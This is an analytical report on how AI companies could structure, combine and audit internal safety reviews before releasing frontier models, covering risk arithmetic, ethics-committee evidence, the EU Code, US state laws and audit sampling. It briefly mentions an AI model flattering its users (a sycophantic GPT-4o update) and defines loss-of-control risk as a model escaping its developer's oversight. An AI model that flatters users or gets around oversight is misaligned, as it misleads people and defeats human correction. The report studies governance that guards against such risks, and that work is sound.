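A company that assigns different harms to different reviewers has to make sure they apply similar standards. Consistency across hazards means accepting about as much risk from biological misuse as from cyberattack, unless there is a good reason to treat them differently. Consistency across models means making similar decisions about models with similar abilities and safeguards. Consistency over time means deciding a case next year as the company would today, unless the facts or its stated rules have changed.

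Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company's reviews are consistent. OpenAI uses the label "High" for both biological and cyber risk, but the two ratings don't necessarily indicate equal danger. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections than Claude Sonnet 4, and it drew a firmer conclusion about biological risk in 2026 than it had from a similar trial result in 2025. Anthropic had other evidence in each case, so these differences may have been justified.

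### How acceptable risks add up

Suppose a developer has separate panels for biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation. Each panel clears a model if it thinks the chance of severe harm from its hazard is at most 1 in 1,000 a year. (The numbers are invented.) If the four risks are independent and each is at the limit, the chance of at least one severe harm in a year is 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 4 in 1,000. A single panel that applied the same limit to all severe harm combined would refuse this release, though all four specialist panels had cleared it.

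None of the specialists made a mistake, but nobody decided how much total risk the company would accept. The company could fix this by setting a total limit of 1 in 1,000 and giving each panel a quarter of it. The panels would also have to agree on what counts as severe harm, which is hard because even laws define it differently.

Separate panels can also be too strict. Suppose each of four panels wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe releases, and any one of them can stop a release. If their mistakes are independent, a safe model passes all four with a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81.5 per cent, so the company blocks about 18.5 per cent of its safe releases. The four panels would accept about four times as much risk as a single panel with the same 5 per cent error rate, and still block nearly four times as many safe models.

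Both results change if the panels' risks or mistakes have a common cause. For example, the main danger in all four areas might be that someone steals the model's files and removes the safeguards. In the extreme case, all four harms happen together or not at all, and the chance of any severe harm is only 1 in 1,000. Similarly, if all four panels rely on the same faulty summary of the model's abilities, they may wrongly block the same 5 per cent of releases. The middle row of the table assumes that half of each panel's risk, and half of its mistakes, come from a common cause and the rest from separate ones.

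| How much the four panels have in common | Yearly chance of any severe harm | Safe releases wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 4 in 1,000 | About 18.5% |
| About half | About 2.5 in 1,000 | About 12% |
| Everything | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

The average number of disasters is the same in every row, four over 1,000 years, even though the bottom row looks safest. If the risks are independent, the four disasters would probably happen in different years, but if they have a single common cause, they would all happen at once. A limit on the chance of *any* severe harm doesn't account for this difference, so a panel should also consider how bad the worst year could be.

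A shared false assumption is more dangerous than either. If all four panels rely on the misuse monitors and the monitors don't work, each risk might really be 5 in 1,000, and the total would be about 20 in 1,000. Four separate clearances would then make the company much more confident than it should be.

Risks can also add up across models. If a company has ten models in use and each carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, the total could be as high as 10 in 1,000. The total would probably be lower for misuse, because an attacker who can choose among ten models will use the most helpful one and gain little from the other nine. Anthropic writes one report on many models, which makes it possible to estimate their combined risk.

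### When several committees judge the same proposal

No developer appears to have published a test in which two review panels judged the same AI model. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers usually need an ethics committee's approval to study people. Several studies have compared how different committees judged the same proposal.

*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) is the best of these studies. It used a planned trial of whether hospitals should pause milk feeds while premature babies receive blood transfusions. Some doctors already paused feeds and others continued them. The researchers sent an identical application to 12 British committees, whose members did not know that others were reviewing it too. Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it. All three objected to the plan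 to enrol babies unless their parents opted out. Another committee had at first called this plan unethical but accepted it after seeing more evidence.

Six of the 12 committees had particular expertise in research on children. One of these rejected the trial, as did two of the other six. Specialist committees can therefore disagree with one another, but the sample is far too small to show that specialists are more lenient.

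In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed two exercises in which committees knew that others were judging the same study. Of the fifteen committees that considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurring urinary infections, nine gave a provisional opinion, which normally means they wanted changes or more information, and six gave an unfavourable one. Of the twenty that considered a study of boxes designed to let newborn babies sleep safely beside their parents, fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one. The committees could not question the researchers, and some of the unfavourable opinions might have changed if they had been able to.

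The committees' concerns differed even more than their decisions. Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments in each committee's minutes into themes and calculated the share of its themes that more than half of the committees had raised. A committee with 20 themes, five of them common, would score 25 per cent. The average was 23 per cent for the herbal medicine trial and 35 per cent for the sleeping boxes. The same method gave an average of 32 per cent for the trial in premature babies. Only one of the 47 sets of minutes scored above 50 per cent. Uneven note-taking may explain some of this variation, but committees clearly spent a lot of time on points that most others did not raise.

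Committees elsewhere have also varied in their decisions. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a study of ways to improve care through 14 American review boards. Twelve approved it through a faster procedure, two took it to a full meeting, and 11 of the 14 sites required documented consent. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* reports that, in a study of the genetics of sepsis, committees in three countries made different decisions for different hospitals. This happened in Italy and Israel even though both had national guidance. AI companies should therefore not expect a written policy to produce consistent decisions by itself.

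These studies have limits as evidence about AI. A company's specialist panels judge different hazards in the same model, whereas the ethics committees all judged the same questions. In the study of premature babies, the British committees were volunteers, and only 27 of the 88 approached agreed to take part. The main dispute in that study was about consent, which is largely a matter of values. An AI panel argues more about facts, such as whether a novice could follow a chatbot's laboratory instructions.

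However, experts can disagree just as widely about facts. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 research teams analysed the same data. About a quarter of their estimates showed a statistically significant negative effect, 16.9 per cent a significant positive effect, and most of the rest no significant effect. Neither the teams' competence nor their earlier beliefs explained the differences. Two competent biology panels might likewise disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed a threshold.

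The committee studies also don't show which committees were right. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* argues that some variation is natural when small groups face hard ethical problems, and that almost any board should catch an obviously unethical study. Twelve committees that all approved a harmful trial would have been consistent but wrong. Disagreement between panels reviewing AI systems is therefore a reason to look more closely at a case, while agreement is only weak evidence that the decision is correct.

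Appointing one committee is the obvious way to end such disagreements. *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* points out that separate reviews cause delays and can lead hospitals to treat patients differently without any ethical justification. In a survey described in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, only 21 per cent of researchers and 31 per cent of committee members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site. But Gale and colleagues note that Britain's practice of sending each multi-site study to one committee largely hides inconsistency without removing it. A company's general panel has the same advantage, but it too looks consistent partly because nobody sees what a different group would have decided.

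A company could test whether its reviews are consistent by removing the model's name from an old case and giving the file to a second group. It would be best to mix the file in with real cases, because Trace and Kolstoe found that when committees knew they were taking part in an exercise, some raised unusually many points and others unusually few.

Records of past decisions could help review boards stay consistent over time. According to *Managing What You Can't Measure*, American review boards have little access to their own earlier decisions and cannot learn from the reasoning of other boards. The paper proposes software that would show a board similar studies it has reviewed before. The board could still decide differently, but it would have to point to different facts or a new ethical argument. An AI panel with such a record could look up the last model with similar scores and see which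 safeguards the panel had required. Members change (OpenAI appoints its panel for one-year terms), so without a record a new panel might not know that it had changed the standard.

### Giving specialists advice or a veto

The simplest way to join specialist and general review is to have specialists on each hazard advise a single panel. Alternatively, each group of specialists can have its own panel with the power to stop a release. A hypothetical release shows how differently these arrangements can work.

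A developer wants to release a chatbot that can run hacking tools. In the first design, the general panel accepts a total yearly risk of severe harm of up to 10 in 10,000. Its advisers estimate the risk at 4 in 10,000 for biological weapons, 9 for cyberattack, 2 for loss of control and 2 for manipulation. The total is about 17, so the panel refuses the release.

The panel then looks for the easiest way to lower the total. If the developer offers the hacking tools only to vetted customers, the cyber estimate falls from 9 to 1 and the total falls to 9, so the panel can approve the release. But one cyber specialist thinks criminals will take over vetted customers' accounts and puts the cyber estimate at 4, which would make the total 12 and exceed the limit. The panel has to settle this disagreement, although most of its members can't judge it themselves. Under rules like OpenAI's in 2025, the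 chair could decide for the panel, and the chief executive could then release the model anyway. If the panel accepts the lower estimate, it could at least be required to write down why, so that others can check its reasoning.

In the second design, each specialist panel has a veto and its own limit of 10 in 10,000. All four panels clear the original release because no single risk is above 10. Customers get the hacking tools without vetting, and the total risk stays at 17 in 10,000.

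The developer could try to prevent this by giving each panel a quarter of the total limit, or 2.5. The biology panel would then have to block even the version with vetted customers, because its estimate is 4, although that version's total of 9 is within the limit. Cyberattack uses only 1 of its 2.5 in that version, so someone could give the spare 1.5 to biology. But that person would need authority over all four panels and a view of all four risks, and would in practice be a small general panel.

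Vetoes protect specialists from being overruled by colleagues who don't understand their hazard. If the biologists think a release is too dangerous, engineers and managers can't outvote them. Each panel's members settle disagreements about their own hazard, but panels often don't need to resolve their differences with each other, since one refusal is enough to stop a release.

Two panels can make conflicting demands of a company. The biology panel might want it to keep users' conversations for a year, to catch someone who asks for dangerous help a little at a time. The manipulation panel might want it to delete them within a month, so that nobody can use them to build profiles of vulnerable people. Each panel could veto the other's solution. The company would need a body to hear appeals, preferably one that excludes the executives responsible for the product, because a veto would mean little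 if they could overrule it.

The designs also differ in how they handle updates after release. Suppose an update three months later makes the chatbot much better at hacking. A general panel should reopen the whole clearance, because it approved the total risk and part of that has changed. With separate vetoes, the cyber panel would reopen its own clearance, but the biology panel might never hear of the update, even though better hacking could weaken the safeguards it had relied on. To prevent this, the company could require a new review by every panel whose clearance assumed weaker hacking ability.

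This example makes the estimates look far more precise than they would be. If the biological risk could be anywhere from 0.4 to 40 in 10,000, adding it to three other guesses won't settle whether a release is safe. The exercise is still useful because specialists have to put their findings on one scale, and the panel can see which uncertainty matters most.

### Referring cases to specialists

A general panel could also review every release and send only some to specialists, which makes sense when specialists are scarce. A company with 20 releases a year and four hazards would need 80 specialist reviews to cover every hazard in every release. If the general panel referred a fifth of the releases, the company would need 16.

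British ethics committees already work partly in this way. The authority that oversees them marks certain committees as suitable for particular types of study, such as those involving children. A study involving children is easy to recognize, but generalists may not notice when a small change to a chatbot needs a biologist's opinion. The company could therefore send a system to specialists whenever it has a new tool, a new group of users or a score above a certain level, even if the general panel sees no problem.

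The specialists would make the final findings about their hazard, and the general panel would still decide whether to release the system. If the panel doubted a finding, it could ask a second group of specialists to review it but could not replace it with its own. Any later change that would have triggered a referral before release should reopen the clearance. The specialists could also add conditions, such as reviewing the case again once a laboratory study finishes.

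### One safety case for every hazard

Companies can also combine findings in a single safety case, which gives the reasons and evidence for thinking a system's risks are acceptable in a particular use. Nuclear power, aviation and other industries have used safety cases for decades, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have adopted them for some decisions.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe four parts:

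- **Scope:** the model, its safeguards, who can use it, and the assumptions behind the argument.
- **Objectives:** what the developer has to show, such as a risk below a stated limit.
- **Arguments:** a set of claims which, if they are all true, show that the system meets the objectives.
- **Evidence:** test results, expert opinions, outside reports and anything else that supports the claims.

In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the yearly chance that the system will cause an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such a disaster, and supports this with a separate claim about each dangerous ability. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such an argument would be good enough for a real model.

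The limit applies to the system as a whole, so the developer can't simply attach four separate clearances. If there were four equal and independent hazards, the chance of each would have to stay below 1 in 40 million, which is too small for any test to measure. The developer would have to multiply several uncertain estimates, such as how many people would try to make a weapon, how many would use the chatbot, and how many would succeed only because of it. Writing out the calculation lets a reviewer challenge its weakest step, but it does not make the estimates reliable.

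Buhl and colleagues suggest that one team write the safety case, a separate internal team review and approve it, and senior managers then decide. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so an unresolved dispute between specialists should count against release. A safety case can also specify when it expires. The example allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. If the model improves beyond those margins, the developer has to write a new case. Setting these limits in advance is clearer than asking a busy panel to notice when an old decision no longer holds.

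This means extra work for staff, who have to keep more records and turn them into an argument. A developer with weak risk management would first have to improve it. Buhl and colleagues think templates and shared standards could reduce the paperwork.

False confidence is a more serious worry. Critics in other industries have complained that safety cases are very hard to write and review well, so a poor one can reassure people without making anyone safer. The people who write one also set out to show that the system is safe, so they may be tempted to ignore evidence that it isn't. There is little research on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though Buhl and colleagues report that most people who work with them consider them effective. A company could ask its reviewers to write the best case against release, then give managers both documents.

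A company that uses a safety case still has to choose a panel, because a manager who can't judge the biological evidence in a specialist's report can't judge it in a safety case either. The company also has to decide whether a biologist who rejects one of the claims can stop the release or only advise.

### The three lines model

Somebody also has to check whether the whole arrangement works. Many companies, especially banks, organise this with the three lines model. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists, for example in risk or law, who help the first line and challenge it. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs. The *Statements of Position* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) include a new version of the model, published in July 2026. *The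 IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary by the advisory firm CRI, still describes the same three roles.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the model to AI companies, with research leads and product managers in the first line, risk and legal staff in the second, and internal auditors in the third. He places a legal team in the second line only if it advises, because a team that makes decisions shares the first line's responsibility. By the same reasoning, a biology panel that gives advice belongs in the second line, but one with a veto is partly responsible for the release and should not be the only group that checks whether its decisions were sound.

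Schuett thinks one of the best arguments for the model is that auditors can find safety practices that don't work. The model would probably also uncover some gaps in coverage, which may arise when two teams each assume the other is dealing with a risk. This might have happened when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without its joint board's approval. Clear roles can also prevent duplicate work, but he would rather have two teams cover a catastrophic risk than none.

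The evidence for the model is poor. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who had heard of the model said their organisations followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Some critics think it gives companies a false sense of security, because each line may rely on the others to catch mistakes. Second-line staff may also adopt the attitudes of the people they are supposed to challenge, or know too little to challenge them. IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* (2026), which gives the profession's own view of its model rather than a research finding, presents coordination among the lines as a way to improve coverage of risks.

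### Internal audit at AI companies

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that directors need someone inside the company who does not report to its executives, because directors work part-time and depend on those executives for information. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a risk is low, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that estimate. Auditors could ask why staff had never tested for a certain danger, sit in on meetings about test results, and hear from employees who are afraid to complain to their managers.

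At a company with several panels, auditors could also check what no single panel sees. They could take ten past clearances, compare the evidence each panel accepted, and find out whether anyone had added up the risks. They could look for clearances that a panel should have reopened but didn't.

The main objection is the expense and delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Repeating that work could have taken more weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can be in a company's interest because a rushed release can be expensive. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But that example involves embarrassing errors, and a company might expect to save much less by delaying a model to avoid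 a catastrophe it considers very unlikely.

Costs also depend on what the auditors examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* rates audits of the model itself as the most expensive and disruptive. They need scarce experts, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of the decision process cover who can approve a release, how staff raise concerns and whether anyone overrode the rules. They are cheaper, and their results stay useful for longer. Major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would arrive after about three releases. A sensible compromise would be to audit the decision process every year and examine a model only when something about its review looks wrong.

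Independence is harder to secure. Internal auditors are usually employees, and Schuett acknowledges that executives often find informal ways to influence them. Outside auditors depend less on executives, but the company has to trust them with sensitive information. The company could combine the two by employing a head of audit and hiring outside specialists for particular jobs. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so most companies would probably need outside help anyway.

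Auditors also have to stay out of the decisions they check. An auditor who helps a panel design its safeguards can't later give an independent opinion of them. IIA Netherlands' *Statements of Position* (2026) describes the profession's guidance that auditors may contribute to risk management but should not take on management's responsibilities.

Reporting to the board gives auditors little protection if the directors are unwilling to challenge the chief executive. At OpenAI, nearly all the nonprofit directors who oversee safety decisions also sit on the company's board. An audit team there would be more independent if it reported to directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board, and if no one else could dismiss its head.

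## What company frameworks, codes and laws require

Until 2025, almost all the rules an auditor could use to judge a company's internal review of AI models were promises that developers had written themselves and could change at will. European and American lawmakers have since made some of these promises legal duties. The new rules leave most of the review's design to the developer, but they differ in which harms a review must cover, what reviewers must know, and whether outsiders can find out who made the deployment decision.

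### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models four extra duties. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (those that could spread widely through the EU market), report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify how a company should organise this work, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail in its chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

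Developers can choose whether to sign the Code. Signing gives them an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that don't sign have to show it by other means. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

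The safety chapter applies to few of the signatories. The experts who led the drafting said they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the Act's threshold for an advanced model, more than 10²⁵ calculations in training, could soon cover hundreds of models.

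The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, by asking for information or ordering a recall. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can go on developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must include a safety margin when deciding this, because tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and someone may get round the safeguards.

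The Code requires the developer to judge each risk and the overall risk, so a company with four separate panels would still need somebody to judge the overall risk. However, the Code accepts ratings in words, such as "moderate", and nobody can add a moderate biological risk to a moderate cyber risk. A company might meet the requirement with little more than a paragraph explaining why it considers the overall risk acceptable.

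The Code is more specific about when to reopen a decision. A developer must update its assessment if it has good reason to think its original justification no longer holds, for example because the model has new tools, has had more training, or has been involved in a near miss. If the developer deliberately makes a change that undermines the justification, it must finish the new assessment before releasing that change. An update that made a chatbot much better at hacking would therefore reopen the whole assessment, including the biological part.

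### The harms in the Code

The Code lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- **CBRN:** the model makes an attack of this kind much easier to carry out, or much worse. Accidents count too.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
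- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power. This is a much wider search than OpenAI's or Anthropic's own policies require.

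But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. This makes OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update hard to classify. A much weaker chatbot can also flatter its users, so a developer could argue that the danger did not come from advanced abilities. The Code doesn't settle the point, although signatories are supposed to interpret doubtful cases in good faith.

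The Code also does not cover biology-only models such as Evo 2, because it applies only to general-purpose models. The American state laws have the same gap.

### Four responsibilities

The Code asks each signatory to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, and describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages risk.
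- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates, and give managers below them responsibility for particular parts.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one executive who does not run research or products helps the owners, checks on them and takes charge of risk assessments.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether all this is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

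Small companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to one board member. For large companies, the division of responsibilities closely resembles the three lines model, with a supervising board above it.

The rule on support and monitoring is the most demanding, because it separates the person who assesses the risk from the people who want to launch the product. xAI's August 2025 plan to give each risk an owner would cover ownership but not support and monitoring. Amazon's testers report to a senior vice president whose team built the model, so Amazon would need another executive, perhaps the chief security officer, for this role.

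The Code does not specify who makes the final decision, so a chief executive could still overrule a review panel. But the signatory has to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, explaining how it decided to go ahead. If the panel had objected, an honest explanation would have to mention it. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

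The Code's expertise requirements apply to the teams that test the model, which must combine technical skill with knowledge of the hazard. The suggested evidence is a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or a widely used test that the team designed. Under the Code, 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable.

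The Code doesn't require similar knowledge of the executives who accept the risk or the committee that oversees them. A panel of managers could review a biological danger and comply, provided biologists had run the tests. Expert testing doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake in interpreting the results, as the miscounted DNA orders in the laboratory trial showed.

### Three American state laws

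California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, both take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois law does not require developers to have a safety framework until January 2028. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, except that Illinois also requires audits. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the laws effectively set a national standard because the most advanced developers operate in all three states.

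The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, applies its main duties to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". They must therefore conduct a review, including before some internal uses, but they can design it themselves. This version does not require a panel, reviewers with particular expertise, or a named decision-maker.

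Its list of harms is shorter than the EU's. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

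The condition about supervision leaves a gap. If a criminal directed a chatbot through each step of an attack on a power grid, the definition might not cover the attack, because the model would be acting under human supervision. The EU Code covers such an attack because it includes help given to human attackers. The Illinois list does not include manipulation.

Because the law requires a company to follow its own framework, commitments that used to be voluntary can become binding. If a developer's framework said its biologists could veto a release, the developer would break the law by overriding their veto. A competitor that promised only to "consider expert views" would be much safer from prosecution. This gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. Companies must publish and justify any major change within 30 days, which makes it harder to remove a promise quietly but doesn't encourage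 them to make one.

The laws may help individual reviewers more directly. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Illinois defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include many members of a review panel. Otherwise, the attorney general enforces the law in all three states.

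### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to serve as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It uses the Code's four risk categories. Its definitions of CBRN and cyber risk repeat the Code almost word for word, and its definition of loss of control combines the Code's wording with the state laws' list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft).

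The severity threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, also comes from state law. It is far lower than the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that caused 500 deaths in hospitals would meet the first threshold but not the second. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because the *Preparedness Framework* sets out its own approach and the other document sets out its legal duties.

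This numerical difference matters less in practice than it appears to. The new framework has three tiers for biological and chemical threats, and the second uses the same test as the older High threshold, which is whether a model can help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI has widened its definition of severe harm but has not lowered the level of ability at which it acts.

The law has had limited influence on how OpenAI handles manipulation. OpenAI had to include this risk because the Code lists it, but the company's approach is still exploratory. The Code asks for measurable risk tiers for all four listed risks and an estimate of each one's likelihood and severity. OpenAI's document provides neither for manipulation.

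OpenAI's public framework appears to fall short of the Code, though the fuller version that the AI Office receives may contain what is missing. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release may be sensible, but it doesn't explain why the company could not roughly estimate the risk.

OpenAI also reads its duties on internal use narrowly. Illinois's text requires companies to manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI applies its framework to internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk of getting around oversight. The framework might therefore not cover a biological danger from a model used only by staff.

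The new framework refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a release. There, the chief executive makes the decision after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. They could presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, but OpenAI does not explain whether they could stop a release that the parent company's leadership wanted. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would break state law by ignoring a rule that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

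Other developers can copy this approach with less work than OpenAI needed to develop it. METR (2025) has published a version of its sample policy that marks the passages derived from the Code.

### Seoul and NIST

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before releasing them and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources for this work.

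The Seoul commitments do not list specific harms, so each company could choose which to cover, which helps explain why published policies address such different dangers. Signatories did not promise to appoint experts or a review panel. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, but the three states now require frameworks that look much like the documents signatories promised.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its general, voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 for organisations of any size that build or use AI. NIST advises them to decide explicitly whether a system should go ahead, make executives responsible for decisions about risk, involve assessors who did not build the system, and use a team with varied expertise. The framework describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, privacy and fairness,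 rather than listing possible disasters. An organisation that followed it closely would have something like a general-purpose review with an open remit.

NIST's guidance on misuse is narrower than the general framework. The second draft, from January 2025, concerns people who deliberately use powerful general models to cause harm, and gives separate advice on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. Under the draft, developers should work out who might misuse a model, test for that misuse, and make sure the risk is under control before deployment. NIST does not seem to have published a final version. A company could use the general framework to set up its panel and the misuse guidance to decide what evidence the panel should read.

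### China's ethics committees

China comes closest to requiring a standing panel. Its general rules on ethics review of science and technology, in force since December 2023, apply to universities, companies and other organisations. An organisation working on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including experts in the relevant technology, ethics and law, and some people from outside the organisation. It reviews projects before work starts and can refuse approval.

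Some projects also need a second expert review, which the authorities arrange. These include projects involving systems that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where people's safety or health is at risk. A powerful chatbot could probably fall into the first group.

China followed these general rules in 2026 with rules specifically on ethics review of AI. An August 2025 draft asked committees to consider matters such as fairness, human control and whether someone can trace responsibility for a system's actions. These committees would consider many everyday harms that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not. But a committee of engineers, ethicists and lawyers might have nobody able to judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, because the general rules ask for expertise in the technology under review, not in each way of misusing it.

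The committee resembles an American biosafety committee in its timing, its outside members and its power to refuse. It also has a similar weakness, because the organisation it reviews appoints its members. Requiring a panel does not guarantee that it will challenge an important project.

### How assessors score company frameworks

Several outside groups grade companies on how well they govern these risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has the most detailed method, with 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The twelve companies that had published a framework scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would have scored 52 per cent.

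Almost all the companies lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a clear threshold for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown dangers. These are serious omissions for internal review, because a panel without a limit has nothing fixed to compare its estimates with. The overall percentages are less informative. A score of 35 per cent means that a framework left out much of what the assessors wanted, but it does not measure how much of the risk the company controls.

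The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) assesses companies against the Code's four responsibilities. At least two of the frameworks it examined mention neither internal nor external audit, and it found no public safety framework for three companies. It credits Anthropic's board and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee for oversight.

Both methods mostly score what companies have published. Anthropic's board counts as providing oversight, although at the time it received the reports on a release without having to approve them. OpenAI's committee also gets credit for oversight, based on documents that do not show how often it has delayed a model. A company with careful reviewers will score badly if its public policy is short. Companies can raise their scores by adding text to their policies, and may score well even if nobody follows those policies.

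Even so, a score can be useful as a minimum check. If a framework doesn't name anyone who can stop a release, outsiders have good reason to ask whether anyone can. Naming someone is a much weaker reason for reassurance. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board, for example, would have scored well but did not prevent the unreviewed test in India.

### What an external audit could verify

An auditor with access to a company's records could find out whether a review panel met, what it read and whether anyone overruled it. Illinois will require such an audit every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

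The auditor will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The auditor's report must describe any major departures and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

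An audit of this kind would probably have caught Microsoft's test in India, because the auditor could have compared the joint board's approvals with a list of the models shown to users. Checking system logs against written promises could also have revealed that Anthropic's filters on some contractors' chats had been off for eleven months. The attack on Hugging Face would have been harder to catch. An auditor who checked only compliance might have found nothing wrong, because OpenAI's framework had no rule on approving the conditions of a test. An auditor who assessed internal controls well might have noticed that monitoring did not cover cyber evaluations.

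How much an auditor finds also depends on how many decisions they examine. Suppose a company makes 40 deployment decisions in a year, skips its review in four of them, and the auditor picks ten at random. The chance that all ten had a proper review is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30 per cent, so the auditor has about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. If the company skipped only one review, the chance of finding it is 25 per cent. The auditor would do better to examine every release of a highly capable model and sample the rest.

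Sampling also fails if the company never recorded a decision, because an auditor who starts from the panel's minutes will see only cases that reached the panel. The auditor would find the missing cases by starting from server records of which models were running and who could use them.

An auditor can also check some aspects of quality. The auditor could rerun a few tests, trace a number in the panel's report back to the raw results, or ask specialists whether the report represented their views fairly. An anonymous survey could show whether staff feel able to raise concerns, which the Code suggests as one sign of a healthy safety culture. But an auditor can't verify that a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster is acceptable, since that is a judgment about values. An audit also can't establish that a model is safe if the best available tests are poor.

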